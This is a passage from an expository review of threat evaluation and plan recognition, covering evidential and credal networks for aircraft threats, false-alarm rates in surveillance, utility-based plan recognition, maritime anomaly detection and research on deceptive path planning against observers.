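Adding the factors gives some odd results. A friendly fighter with long-range weapons can score 4 in peacetime just for flying close by, and an aircraft that cannot attack can score 6 if it is hostile enough. Multiplying the factors would give both a score of zero. Benavoli and colleagues describe their formula for intent as an illustration, since the real relationship depends on doctrine and rules of engagement.

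Other relationships are uncertain rules with a range of confidence. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a radio signal to which friendly aircraft should reply correctly. In the model, a correct reply means the aircraft is friendly in 95% to 100% of cases. No reply means it is non-friendly in only 10% to 30% of cases, since friendly aircraft also fail to answer. The network represents this second rule by giving 0.1 to "non-friendly", 0.7 to "friendly" and 0.2 to "unknown". It has the same pair of rules for whether the aircraft is keeping to a flight plan.

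The 13 variables have 2,661,120 possible combinations of values, and a belief function can assign mass to any set of them. A direct calculation had not finished after 48 hours. Benavoli and colleagues instead combine only the relationships that share a variable, remove that variable, and move on to the next. The largest table then has 385 combinations, and the calculation takes three seconds. The program also stores intermediate results in a tree, so when a report about the fire-control radar arrives, it recalculates only the branch between that report and the threat level.

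### Checking the evidential network

Benavoli and colleagues tried a sequence of nine reports about one intruder, beginning with political tension and an evasive manoeuvre and ending with countermeasures and an active fire-control radar. The distribution over threat levels started flat and gradually narrowed, with a final peak at 8. When they varied individual reports, the fire-control radar had the most influence, as it should because it counts double. However, turning the radar off ought to lower the whole distribution by exactly two levels, and their published figures fall by three.

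They also tested extreme cases. With no evidence, they report the same probability for all 11 threat levels and describe the model as balanced, but this doesn't follow from the printed rules. Under those rules, an aircraft that replies correctly is almost certainly friendly, and one that doesn't reply is still friendly at least 70% of the time. So an observer who knows nothing about the reply should conclude that the aircraft is probably friendly, which makes a threat level of 10 much less likely than the others.

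Hammond ran their program on the case where every sign points to danger and got 0.40 for level 10, 0.32 for level 9, 0.16 for level 8 and 0.12 for level 7. Applying the printed rules by hand gives 0.05 for level 10 and 0.57 for level 9. Changing the rule about missing replies from "10% to 30%" to "at least 10%", and the rule about flight plans likewise, reproduces the program's four figures exactly, so the program probably did not apply the upper limits. A mistake of this size can evidently go unnoticed in published tests that look reasonable, because nobody knows the correct threat level in advance.

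### Is an explicit "unknown" worth having?

The argument for belief functions is that they distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. Hammond argues that a Bayesian network cannot do this, since it may give 0.5 both when strong arguments are tied and when there is no information at all. An officer might want to know the difference, because another look with a sensor would probably be more useful when information is missing. Hammond therefore expects evidential networks to rank threats more realistically, although he admits that the mathematics is considerably more complex. He bases this on what the method can express, which doesn't settle whether its rankings are better.

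A Bayesian network can represent unreliable sources directly. For the two sources that disagreed, we can take 0.6 as the probability that source A is working properly and 0.5 as the probability that source B is, and assume that a source that isn't working reports "hostile" or "not hostile" at random. With a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule then gives "hostile" a probability of 0.57. If only one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, the same reports give 0.013. The belief of 0.43 from Dempster's rule does not depend on how common hostile aircraft are, unless someone adds that as a further source.

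A method without an explicit prior can also count the prior twice. In the printed rules of Benavoli and colleagues, an aircraft that doesn't answer the IFF signal gets a belief of 0.70 in "friendly", and so does one that has left its flight plan. If an aircraft does both, Dempster's rule combines the two beliefs into one of 0.90, so two suspicious signs make the aircraft look safer than one. The 0.70 is high mainly because most aircraft are friendly, and the rule treats that one fact as two pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule would count it once. If 5% of aircraft are hostile, and each sign alone raises the probability of hostility to 20%, two independent signs together raise it to 54%.

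A better-known objection, which goes back to the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, concerns sources that conflict strongly. Suppose one sensor gives 0.99 to "fighter" and 0.01 to "drone", and another gives 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "drone". Only "drone" gets any weight from both, so Dempster's rule discards the conflicting 99.99% of the combined weight and concludes that the object is certainly a drone, even though both sensors rated that very unlikely.

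This example is less damaging than it looks. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if each sensor really rules out the other sensor's most likely type. The problem comes from the zeros, which belief functions make easy to avoid. Moving 0.05 from each sensor's most likely type to "unknown" gives combined masses of 0.48 for "fighter", 0.48 for "airliner" and 0.01 for "drone". A designer still has to remember to do this. The large amount of discarded conflict is also a useful warning that a sensor may be faulty, but dividing by what remains removes that warning from the final figures.

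A more practical difficulty, which Benavoli and colleagues accept, is that belief functions cannot be used directly for decisions. They therefore convert the functions into ordinary probabilities with the "pignistic" transformation, which divides each unknown mass equally among the possibilities it covers. In the example with sources A and B, half of the 0.29 goes to "hostile", bringing its total to 0.57. This happens to match the Bayesian answer with a prior of 0.5.

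The conversion removes the distinction between having no evidence and having evenly balanced evidence, just before someone has to act on the result. The result also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If the observer knows nothing, "hostile" gets a probability of 0.5 when the only alternative is "not hostile", but 0.25 when the possibilities are "attacker", "protester", "lost pilot" and "damaged aircraft", of which only "attacker" is hostile.

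### Probability intervals over the Alps

*Credal networks for military identification problems* (Antonucci, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2007) gives a similar list. Switzerland sets up no-fly zones around places such as dams, nuclear power plants and the World Economic Forum in Davos. The pilot of a civil aircraft that enters one may intend to crash into the target (a renegade), want to make a point (a provocateur), have made a mistake, or have technical trouble.

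There were few past cases to count, so the Swiss Air Force's experts supplied probability ranges based on principles such as "a renegade is not expected to use balloons or gliders". A credal network uses these ranges directly. It is equivalent to a set of Bayesian networks, one for each way of choosing exact values within the ranges, and it outputs the lowest and highest probabilities that any of them gives.

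The network infers the pilot's aim from nine factors, including height, speed, flight path and reactions to radio calls. It also represents each sensor's coverage of the area and its reliability in the current weather. Because experts would have found it very hard to give consistent probabilities for dozens of combinations of sensor, height and cloud, Antonucci and colleagues asked them to rate reliability as high, medium or low, then converted the answers into intervals. They also recorded which things a sensor is likely to confuse. For example, a television camera may mistake a light aircraft for a glider, but not for a helicopter.

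Disagreement between sensors widens the interval. Suppose two sensors are each right at least 90% of the time, and the prior is 0.5. If both report "hostile", the probability of "hostile" lies between 0.988 and 1. If they disagree, it lies anywhere from 0 to 1. Antonucci and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a Bayesian network would give about 0.5, which would not distinguish ignorance from indifference. But an interval from 0 to 1 doesn't help someone who has to decide, and their model produces it after any disagreement if either sensor might be perfect, however accurate the sensors are. If the experts can say that each sensor is right between 90% and 99% of the time, the interval after a disagreement shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.92.

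The observer can use the intervals to reject any explanation whose highest probability is below the lowest probability of another, though more than one explanation may remain. In a simulated test, a helicopter flew very low towards a site in the Alps without sending an identification code. The network's results ruled out a renegade and a mistake, but left both a provocateur and a damaged aircraft as possible explanations. With better height sensors, only the provocateur remained.

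Antonucci and colleagues say that this was the answer built into the scenario, but the caption to their results describes a helicopter that entered because of technical difficulties. If the caption is right, the extra information led to the wrong answer. The probability of a renegade is also more worrying than they suggest, because its upper limit was exactly zero. If that came from a zero in the experts' figures, no further evidence could raise it.

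### From aircraft to ships

Hammond adapted Benavoli and colleagues' method to help a warship rank several possible attackers at sea. His network has 16 variables, and its main formula is

threat priority = 2 × capability + attack possibility + firing constraints

Capability ranges from 0 to 4 and depends on the target's weapons and their range. Attack possibility ranges from 0 to 7 and combines the target's behaviour with how hostile the area is. He prefers the term "attack possibility" to "hostile intent" because it doesn't imply that the observer knows what the enemy wants. The total can reach 18, so the program rescales it to a maximum of 10.

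The formula adds firing constraints, which lower a target's priority when bad weather or nearby friendly ships make it hard to shoot at. If two attackers were otherwise identical, the warship would deal first with the one away from friendly ships. The other attacker is just as dangerous, though this may be a sensible order for firing. The formula can also give a harmless merchant ship 3 points for being easy to hit because the weather is calm and no one else is nearby. A vessel behaving suspiciously in a storm, close to friendly ships, could get the same 3 points for its behaviour.

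Hammond calls the numerical scales arbitrary and says that analysts can change them to suit their needs. He warns that his rules may not be the most accurate. The rules are a reasonable starting point for discussion with officers, who could say whether capability should count double, but they are a weak basis for comparing one ship's score of 7 with another's 8.

### What would make a score of 8 correct?

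Analysts can check whether a threat estimate is calibrated, as forecasters do with probabilities of rain, only if it is the probability of an outcome that someone can observe, such as "this aircraft will fire on the ship within ten minutes if nobody stops it". They can't check a threat score of 8 out of 10, because no event corresponds to it. Even the 66.1% in Hammond's small network is the probability that an aircraft "is a threat", and the example doesn't include a definition of what would have to happen for that to be true.

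Even once the outcome is defined, it can still be hard to observe. If the ship shoots the aircraft down, nobody learns what the aircraft would have done. This is most likely to happen to aircraft with the highest scores, so records of real engagements would be least informative about them, even though accuracy matters most in those cases.

The thesis *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems* notes that armed forces already use many systems for threat evaluation and weapon allocation (TEWA), but it is unclear how to measure their performance. In *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*, Johansson and Falkman (2008) propose counting how many defended assets survive simulated attacks. They run each algorithm on the attacks and pass its threat values to a program that assigns weapons to targets. Better threat values should lead to better use of the weapons,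 and so to more surviving assets.

This tests the scores in practice without requiring them to be probabilities. But it tests the scores and the weapon program together, so a good ranking could do badly if the program allocates weapons poorly. If ammunition is plentiful, shooting at everything that comes near would also do well, unless the simulation includes harmless aircraft and a penalty for hitting them. And if the weapon program uses only the order of the targets, adding 2 to every score would not change the result.

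The designers of a simulation or an exercise know each aircraft's orders, so they could also count how many aircraft with a given score had orders to attack. If 30 of the 100 aircraft that scored 8 had such orders, a score of 8 would mean a 30% chance of an attack in that exercise. The figure would be much lower over a busy civilian air route, where harmless aircraft are far more common.

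## How should plans that are rare but dangerous be handled?

Most of the people, boats and aircraft under observation are harmless, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 track in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a detector catches 95% of attackers but flags 1% of harmless tracks. Out of a million tracks, 100 belong to attackers and 999,900 are harmless. The detector flags 95 of the attackers and 9,999 of the harmless tracks, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

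Catching more attackers would hardly raise the share of alarms that are right. If the detector caught all 100, that share would be about 1.0%. If it instead flagged only 0.01% of harmless tracks, the share would be 49%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, similarly argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits the performance of programs that detect computer break-ins.

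### When to act on an alarm

An alarm that is right 0.9% of the time still tells the observer something, because the probability of an attack was only 0.01% before it. Whether 0.9% is enough depends on what the observer would do next. Let p be the probability that the track belongs to an attacker. Let F be the cost of acting against a harmless track, and M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that acting would have prevented. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is therefore better when

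p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the alarm concerns a small boat near a warship. Pointing a camera at a harmless boat wastes 1 unit of effort, and pointing it at an attacker prevents harm worth 1,000 units on average. The threshold is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the alarm easily justifies using the camera. But sinking a harmless boat might be as bad as the attack, in which case F and M are equal and the threshold is 50%. Opening fire at 0.9% would be justified only if the attack were about 105 times as bad as killing an innocent crew.

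The formula needs a probability, so a threat score of 8 out of 10 cannot be used in it. M also depends on how well the response works. If the warship acted so late that it could stop only half of all attacks, M would be half as large and the threshold would rise.

A closer look can provide evidence that the first alarm did not. Suppose a patrol reports weapons on 90% of attackers' boats and, by mistake, on 1% of harmless ones. If it reports weapons on a flagged boat, the probability of an attack is 46%, still just below the threshold for firing. This assumes the report is new evidence, not a second sighting of the behaviour that set off the alarm.

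*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security. Acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper therefore studies policies for how long to wait before responding. Waiting is also risky, because a fast boat may reach the warship before more evidence arrives.

### Unusual behaviour and dangerous plans

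An observer can look for hostile plans directly (suspicious plan recognition) or for behaviour that no harmless plan explains (anomalous plan recognition). Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka use these terms in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*.

Suspicious plan recognition needs a library that includes the hostile plans. This is practical when people know what to look for, as with a fight in a train station. In *Identifying Terrorist Activity with AI Plan Recognition Technology*, Jarvis, Lunt and Myers (2004) applied plan recognition to sets of up to 20 security alerts to help intelligence analysts separate real threats from false alarms. Attacks on airport terminals have few recorded examples, and nobody can list every way of preparing one. In such cases, a library of normal behaviour is easier to build, and the program can flag whatever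 doesn't fit it.

Recognising anomalies is also quicker, because the program only has to check whether any normal plan fits, not find the most probable one. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's program marks the parts of a plan library that match each observation, but leaves a plan unmarked if its steps would be in the wrong order. If no complete plan is marked, the behaviour is anomalous.

Checking behaviour against a library of normal plans gives a yes or a no, but the threshold for acting requires a probability. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka acknowledge that no generally accepted way exists to measure how badly behaviour fails to fit a library. The check can also flag a traveller who turns back for a forgotten phone and miss a bomber who takes a normal route straight to the departure hall.

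One system combines two approaches. It flags behaviour that fits no plan in its library, and when some plans do fit, it ranks them by expected cost, which is each plan's probability multiplied by the harm it would do to the observer. This ranking is called utility-based plan recognition.

### From the worst case to the expected cost

Ranking plans by probability alone can hide rare but dangerous ones. Avrahami-Zilberbrand (2009) points out in *Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition* that many recognisers return only a few of the most probable explanations, such as the top three. If a plan to bring down a computer system ranked fourth, the person who needs to know about it could miss it.

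The idea of taking danger into account came from *RESC* (Tambe and Rosenbloom, 1995), which describes a program designed to track an opponent's manoeuvres in real time in simulated air combat. Suppose the opponent turns towards the program's own aircraft. He may be about to fire a missile, starting a half-turn to run away, or simply following his flight plan. The radar can't detect the missile, and waiting for certainty could be fatal, so the program assumes the most harmful explanation and prepares to evade. If the opponent keeps turning until he faces his own base, the program reinterprets the turn as running away.

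Tambe and Rosenbloom's program assumes the worst case selectively, mainly when it must decide quickly and has no other way to choose. They warn that the strategy can be too pessimistic, since in the absolute worst case the only option is to flee. When there is time, the program can instead turn its own aircraft by 15 to 20 degrees and check whether the opponent adjusts his course. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka therefore overstate when they write that the program always prefers the worst case, however unlikely. But when it does assume the worst, it doesn't consider how likely that case is. In one test, the opponent's missiles differed substantially from the program's worst-case assumptions, and the program failed to track him correctly.

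Utility-based recognition also takes probability into account. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka illustrate it with an airport passenger who walks, stops and bends down. The camera doesn't show whether she has a bag, so the program gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 before she bends down. In the plan library, a passenger who has stopped with a bag puts it down next with probability 0.2, and one who has stopped without a bag picks one up with probability 0.3. Putting a bag down has a cost of 10, because the passenger might leave it behind.

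| Explanation | Calculation | Probability | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bag down | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Picking a bag up | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.25, gives the probabilities. Picking a bag up is more probable, but putting one down ranks first because it has the higher expected cost. In a longer version of the example, the passenger then walks on. She most probably has her bag with her, but the possibility that she is walking without one ranks first by expected cost.

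This ranking is closer to the worst-case strategy than it appears. Picking up a bag has a cost of zero, so its expected cost is zero whatever its probability. Putting a bag down would still rank first if its probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.4, because its expected cost would be 0.001. A separate rule prevents constant alarms by requiring the highest expected cost to reach a set level. When attacks are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so this level should roughly equal F, the cost of a false alarm. The costs also have to be finite. A pilot who assigns an infinite cost to his own death will always assume there is a missile unless he is certain there isn't one.

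The cost of 10 for a bag on the floor is hard to choose because it is an average over all such bags, most of which contain clothes. If one bag in ten million contained a bomb, and a bomb did 100 million units of damage, the average cost would be 10. An expert who enters 10 directly combines estimates of how often bags contain bombs and how much damage bombs do into one number, which makes each estimate hard to check.

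### Three hundred paths and 164 tracks

To test anomaly detection, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka divided the ground into squares and stored the sequence of squares each normal track passed through. Neighbouring squares overlapped slightly so that someone who strayed a little from a stored track would still match it, and a larger overlap tolerates more straying.

One test used three routes from CAVIAR, a European collection of surveillance videos: a normal curved path, a similar path that bends differently towards the end, and a path that turns back. The test used 100 copies of each, with random errors of about 11 cm added to imitate a realistic tracker. When the squares overlapped by 11 to 15 cm, the program flagged every abnormal path and no normal ones (perfect recall and precision).

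Those scores don't reflect when the alarm came. With an overlap of less than about 12 cm, the program on average flagged the path with the different bend before it had left the normal route. Such an alarm counts as correct, although the person had not yet done anything unusual. The timing was best at 16 cm, just outside the perfect range, with 1% of the alarms too early and 1% too late. With an overlap of 15 cm, the program took about 2.5 seconds after the turn to detect every case of the path that turns back. That may be soon enough for a guard at a screen but not for an automatic door. The 300 paths are also copies of only three walks, so they are poor evidence about a real crowd.

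The other test used 164 normal tracks from a commercial camera system, supplied by AVNET, an Israeli research consortium. The program repeatedly learned from about nine-tenths of the tracks and checked the rest. It wrongly flagged four tracks, or about 2.4%. In a station with 50,000 visitors a day, that rate would produce about 1,200 false alarms daily. With only 164 tracks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 6%. The program also detected a person who turned back and one who stood still for a long time, but one track of each kind is too few to establish a detection rate.

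The tests of expected cost used simulated behaviour. In the largest, the program observed 100 drivers who zigzagged between two lanes and 100 who drove safely, and one lane report in ten was wrong. The program added up the costs of apparent lane changes over 20 observations. With the best threshold, it caught every zigzagging driver and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones. But if only one driver in a thousand zigzagged, instead of half, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

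### A ferry at the wrong dock

Plan recognition should be most useful for threats that look normal from moment to moment. Auslander, Gupta and Aha (2012) tested this in *Maritime Threat Detection using Plan Recognition* with simulated boats on the Potomac River near Washington. The US Navy wants early warning of small-boat attacks, but an alarm that goes off whenever a boat comes too close is of little use in a narrow, busy channel.

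They compared two plan recognisers with a behaviour recogniser. One plan recogniser uses a hierarchical planner to generate the expected route and speeds for each routine goal. The other retrieves expected routes from a small set of stored cases. Both discard plans that a boat's movements contradict, and report an anomaly when no plan remains. The behaviour recogniser applies weighted rules to a boat's current behaviour, such as a rule that a moving boat is not docked. It had performed best in their earlier work on maritime threats.

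Each of the four scenarios ran ten times. In one, a ferry that normally shuttles between two docks goes to a third. In another, two motorboats approach each other head-on and one breaks the rules by not turning. The table shows three of the scenarios.

| | Planner | Stored cases | Behaviour rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine ferry: activities labelled correctly | 85.9% | 83.9% | 77.6% |
| Ferry to the wrong dock: activities labelled correctly | 92.8% | 93.8% | 56.4% |
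| Ferry to the wrong dock: delay before detection | 118 s | 27 s | Never detected |
| Boat that won't turn: anomaly labelled correctly | 88.1% | 90.5% | 97.1% |
| Boat that won't turn: delay before detection | 90.4 s | 64.7 s | 10.7 s |

The behaviour recogniser could not detect the ferry's detour because it had no information about the intended route, and cruising towards the wrong dock looks just like cruising towards the right one. It was much faster at detecting the boat that refused to turn, taking 10.7 seconds compared with 64.7 for the other approach. At 30 knots, a boat covers about 165 metres in the shorter time and a kilometre in the longer, so the difference could decide whether a crew has time to react. According to the paper's abstract, the behaviour recogniser did significantly better on this kind of anomaly, but according to its results section, the differences in accuracy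 were not significant. Auslander and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which seems sensible because they fail in different ways.

The plan recognisers had an advantage they would lose on a real river. A planner generated the boats' movements, and the planner-based recogniser used the same model of how boats behave. The researchers wrote the stored cases by hand for the boats in the test. Real captains take detours for fuel, weather and passengers, and each detour missing from the stored cases would raise an alarm. The planner controlled at most four boats in any scenario, and the anomalies were a changed route and a traffic violation, neither of which is necessarily hostile. The study therefore shows which kinds of deviation each method can detect, but not how many false alarms ordinary traffic in a busy harbour would cause.

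### Who sets the costs, and who pays them

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's method counts only costs to the observer. It leaves out the harm to a passenger who misses her flight because of a needless search, unless the observer chooses to include it. This choice can change the decision. If the probability of a dangerous plan is 0.9% and missing it costs 1,000 units, a search is justified when a false alarm costs 1 unit of staff time. If the passenger's lost time and embarrassment raise the cost of a false alarm to 20 units, the probability needed to justify a search rises to 2%, and the search is no longer justified. The omission matters most in strikes based on patterns of behaviour, where a false alarm can kill an innocent person.

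In practice, people often decide indirectly how to weigh missed threats against false alarms, by adjusting an alarm until its output is tolerable. France tried algorithmic video surveillance around the 2024 Paris Olympics, and Vie publique, a French government information site, published the official evaluation. Operators set some thresholds to keep false alarms from disrupting their work. The Paris transport operator RATP set the speed that would count as a sudden crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. This spared staff the disruption, but it also means nobody can tell whether the system would have recognised a dangerous rush.

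The alerts for abandoned objects show that a correct detection is not always useful. The national railway, SNCF, received 270 of them during the Olympics. Of these, 168 were false, often because the software mistook station furniture for luggage. Another 81 correctly identified cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered the remaining 21 relevant. RATP had 193 alerts and found two of them useful. The software also mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. The same few people may trigger the alarm day after day, which a false-alarm rate averaged over everyone in a station does not show.

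When attacks are very rare, an agency may also judge its detector by how well it finds something more common. In the US Transportation Security Administration's SPOT programme, officers watched airport passengers for behaviour that might indicate a threat. An internal validation study counted outcomes such as carrying a fraudulent document as signs of a high-risk passenger. The Intercept (2015) obtained programme records in which nearly 90% of the arrests were for being in the country illegally, and nothing suggested that any of those arrested had links to terrorism. People involved in the programme said that its checklist drew partly on methods for catching drug smugglers and undocumented immigrants. A detector can therefore do well on the substitute measure without being good at finding attackers, and the people it does find still face consequences such as arrest.

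SPOT had cost about $900 million by 2013, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in *Aviation Security*. GAO examined reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. A sign that is about as common in honest passengers as in dangerous ones barely changes the probability of a threat, so nearly everyone who shows it will be harmless. TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme in the 2017 fiscal year and cut its list of signs from 94 to 36. It then gave GAO 178 sources to support the shorter list. GAO found valid evidence in three of them, covering eight of the 36 signs.

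## What if the observed agent hides its goal?

The methods described so far assume that the agent acts without considering the observer. An attacker who knows he is being watched can choose his actions partly to influence what the observer infers. Any cue he can imitate can then become worthless. For example, the column's turn north is no longer evidence of an attack once attackers make it no more often than patrols do.

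In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered (2021) identified 20 assumptions that researchers make in goal recognition that uses a model of the world. Unless they state otherwise, researchers usually assume keyhole recognition, in which the agent does not react to being observed. A "naive" observer is one that always makes this assumption.

Recognisers also tend to assume that the agent is rational, but they calculate this from the observer's estimate of each action's drawbacks rather than the agent's own. A smuggler who drives 20 km out of his way to avoid a checkpoint is acting rationally, because an arrest would be worse for him than using more petrol. A recogniser that counts only distance treats the detour as evidence against his true destination.

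Masters and Vered also warn that researchers use "noise" both for reports of events that never happened and for real but inefficient actions. If a program confuses the two and treats a deliberate detour as a sensor error, it loses its best sign that something is wrong.

### Concealment, ambiguity and misdirection

An agent that conceals its actions leaves the observer without evidence, as when a column moves while no drone is overhead. An ambiguous agent lets the observer watch but acts in a way that fits several goals. An agent that uses misdirection acts in a way that makes a false goal look the most likely.

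Concealment and ambiguity leave an observer uncertain, and a good recogniser shows this by giving several goals similar probabilities. Misdirection is more dangerous because the recogniser gives a high probability to the wrong goal, and its output looks the same as when it is right. In one simulation in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), the observer was almost 100% sure of the wrong goal for several steps in the middle of the journey and did not switch to the right one until about step 30.

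### How long a route can hide its destination

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) worked out how far an agent can travel before its route reveals its destination. Their observer uses a simplified form of Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference. For each goal, it takes the shortest distance to that goal from the agent's current position and subtracts the shortest distance to it from the starting point. The goal with the lowest result is the most probable. The "last deceptive point" is the last place on the route where the true goal is not more probable than every other goal.

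The map limits how late this point can come. Let a be the shortest distance from the start to the true goal, b the shortest distance from the start to another possible goal, and c the distance between the two goals. The true goal must be in the lead once the agent is closer to it than

(c + a − b) / 2

If there are several other goals, the smallest result applies. Suppose the bridge and a supply depot are both 20 km by road from where the column starts, and a 10 km link road connects them. By the formula, the bridge will be the most probable goal for the last 5 km, whatever route the column takes. At 30 km/h, that gives the guards ten minutes' warning. Adding a village 2 km from the bridge and 20 km from the start would cut the guaranteed warning to two minutes. These figures assume that all the goals have equal priors and that the true one is on the list. The most probable goal may also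 be only slightly more probable than the next.

Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of route on 50 problems using maps from video games, with four possible goals in each. The shortest routes averaged 215.9 in length. Routes that hid the goal all the way to the limit averaged 248.7, or 15% more, so an agent with some time to spare could take one. Even the shortest routes, which were not meant to deceive, often left the observer unsure. On 40% of them, the true goal did not yet look the most likely halfway to the limit.

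The observer in these tests was a program that used only the agent's starting point and current position, which made it easy to fool in one respect. A person who saw someone reach a possible destination and carry on would immediately rule that place out, but the program would not. The results are also about movement, and Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) note that this is true of most research on deceptive planning. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, they extend it to other kinds of plan.

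### People who expect a trick

Warning people about deception does not seem to help them much. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, showed 69 people part of an agent's route across a map and told them that it might be hiding its destination, though some agents were honest. The participants were less accurate than a naive recognition program, even about honest agents, and after a quarter of the route they did little better than chance. Early in the honest agents' routes, they tended to favour a false destination over the true one, presumably because they suspected a trick.

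On average, even the most erratic agent did not make the naive program favour a false goal over the true one. With an honest agent, the true goal's probability was on average 0.24 higher than that of the most probable false goal. With the most erratic agent, this lead fell to about 0.01, but some of the agent's routes were more than four times the shortest length.

*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 320 people watched a team of agents and guessed which two of three locations it was heading for. Only some participants were warned that the team might be deceptive. Scores combined accuracy with confidence. Deceptive movement lowered them, mostly before step 16 of 20, and misdirection lowered them more than ambiguity did. The warning made no consistent difference, although with about 40 people in each condition the study could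 have missed a modest effect.

People also did worse when an honest team was heading for the more distant locations, because they tended to expect it to go to the nearer ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated this part with a mirrored map, so a preference for one side of the screen did not cause it.

Both studies provide little evidence about trained observers with a lot at stake. But the results make sense, because people can't tell from a general warning which observations to distrust.

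### Making deception harder

An observer can allow for deception by expecting less efficient behaviour, which in Ramírez and Geffner's formula means lowering β. This reduces the observer's error when a driver takes a road to mislead, but the observer also learns less from honest drivers.

A more selective approach is to measure how well the behaviour fits its best-matching goal, and to trust the probabilities less when even that fit is poor. Liu and colleagues credit this measure to later work by Masters and Sardina, and describe it as the only recognition model that detects deception in a sequence of decisions. It would detect a long detour past a false goal, but would miss an ambiguous route that is also the shortest way to several goals. It could also flag a lost driver as deceptive.

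Some evidence is also harder to fake. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, point out that false signals in a computer network use few resources, whereas a vehicle that moves deceptively uses up time and energy. Suppose the guards give the column a 0.31 probability of attacking, and it tells them by radio that it is on patrol. If 90% of patrols and 80% of attackers would say so, the probability falls only to 0.29. If the column instead stops and lets the guards search its vehicles, which 90% of patrols but only 5% of attackers would do, it falls to 0.02. The guards therefore have to estimate how often an attacker would be willing to give the reassuring sign, and records of past attackers may be a poor guide to that once the enemy knows what the guards look for.

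The observer can sometimes also change the surroundings so that agents reveal their goals earlier. Goal recognition design is a method for finding the smallest changes that do this. Its usual measure is the greatest distance an agent can travel before its goal becomes clear. In a three-goal example in Wayllace's *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (2021), blocking three moves on a small grid cuts this distance from four steps to two. The thesis extends the approach to actions with uncertain outcomes and to better sensors, which let the observer tell apart positions that had looked the same.

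The guards could get more warning for the bridge by closing the link road. If the roads to the bridge and the depot divide 12 km before each of them, a column switching from one to the other would have to drive 24 km through the fork. The formula then gives 12 km instead of 5, so the guaranteed warning rises from 10 minutes to 24.

However, Wayllace assumes that the agent is not reacting to the observer, and Masters and Sardina note that such changes can make misdirection easier. When the roads separate early, a column that sets off towards the depot looks convincingly harmless from the fork onwards. It would have to come back to the fork to attack the bridge, so the guards would still get their 24 minutes, unless they had already sent their reserves to the depot.

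### When each side models the other

Persiani and Hellström divide this kind of reasoning into orders in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. An observer who thinks that a robot is going to the door is using first-order reasoning. A robot that considers what the observer thinks its goal is uses second-order reasoning. They want robots to do this so that people can understand them, but a deceptive agent needs the same ability. An observer who allows for deception needs third-order reasoning, an agent who expects a suspicious observer needs fourth-order reasoning, and so on without end.

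Game theory avoids this regress by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In 2021, Masters and Vered knew of no model of deception based on goal recognition in which the observer was suspicious. Rostobaya and colleagues have since modelled an attacker heading for one of two goals and a defender who sees every move. After each move, the defender must permanently commit some resources to one of the goals. The defender tries to maximise the resources at the true goal, and the attacker tries to minimise them.

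In their equilibrium, the defender watches for new progress towards the goal that was initially more likely. If the attacker moves 2 km and ends up 1 km closer to that goal than ever before, the defender chooses that goal with probability 1/2. The new progress on any route to a goal adds up to the original distance, so an attacker heading for the more likely goal faces the same expected defence on any route that avoids the other goal, and gains nothing from a detour.

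The attacker's strategy makes the observations uninformative for part of the journey. Suppose that 60 of every 100 attackers are bound for the first goal and 40 for the second. Twenty of the 60 turn off early, and the other 40 stay on the route to the second goal. An attacker still on that route is then equally likely to be going to either goal, so the defender cannot gain by trusting the route as a sign of the goal or by discounting it.

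In one test with these proportions, the equilibrium defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal, compared with 11 for a defender who used ordinary inference. This small gap probably understates the risk of ordinary inference, because the attacker was playing the equilibrium strategy. An attacker who set out to exploit the ordinary defender might have held that defender's average below 11, whereas no attacker can push the equilibrium defender's average below 11.4.

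How well deception works also depends on the terrain. Without obstacles, both defenders did equally well, and in one layout the attacker did best by going straight to the goal. Ambiguous routes worked better than misdirection against the equilibrium defender, whereas Chen and colleagues found the opposite with people. A defender who expects misdirection is probably less likely to be fooled by it.

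The model assumes that both sides know the two goals and their prior probabilities, and that one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. Guards at a real bridge would have to guess what the attackers want and what they know. If those guesses are wrong, the calculated response may not be the best one against the actual attackers.

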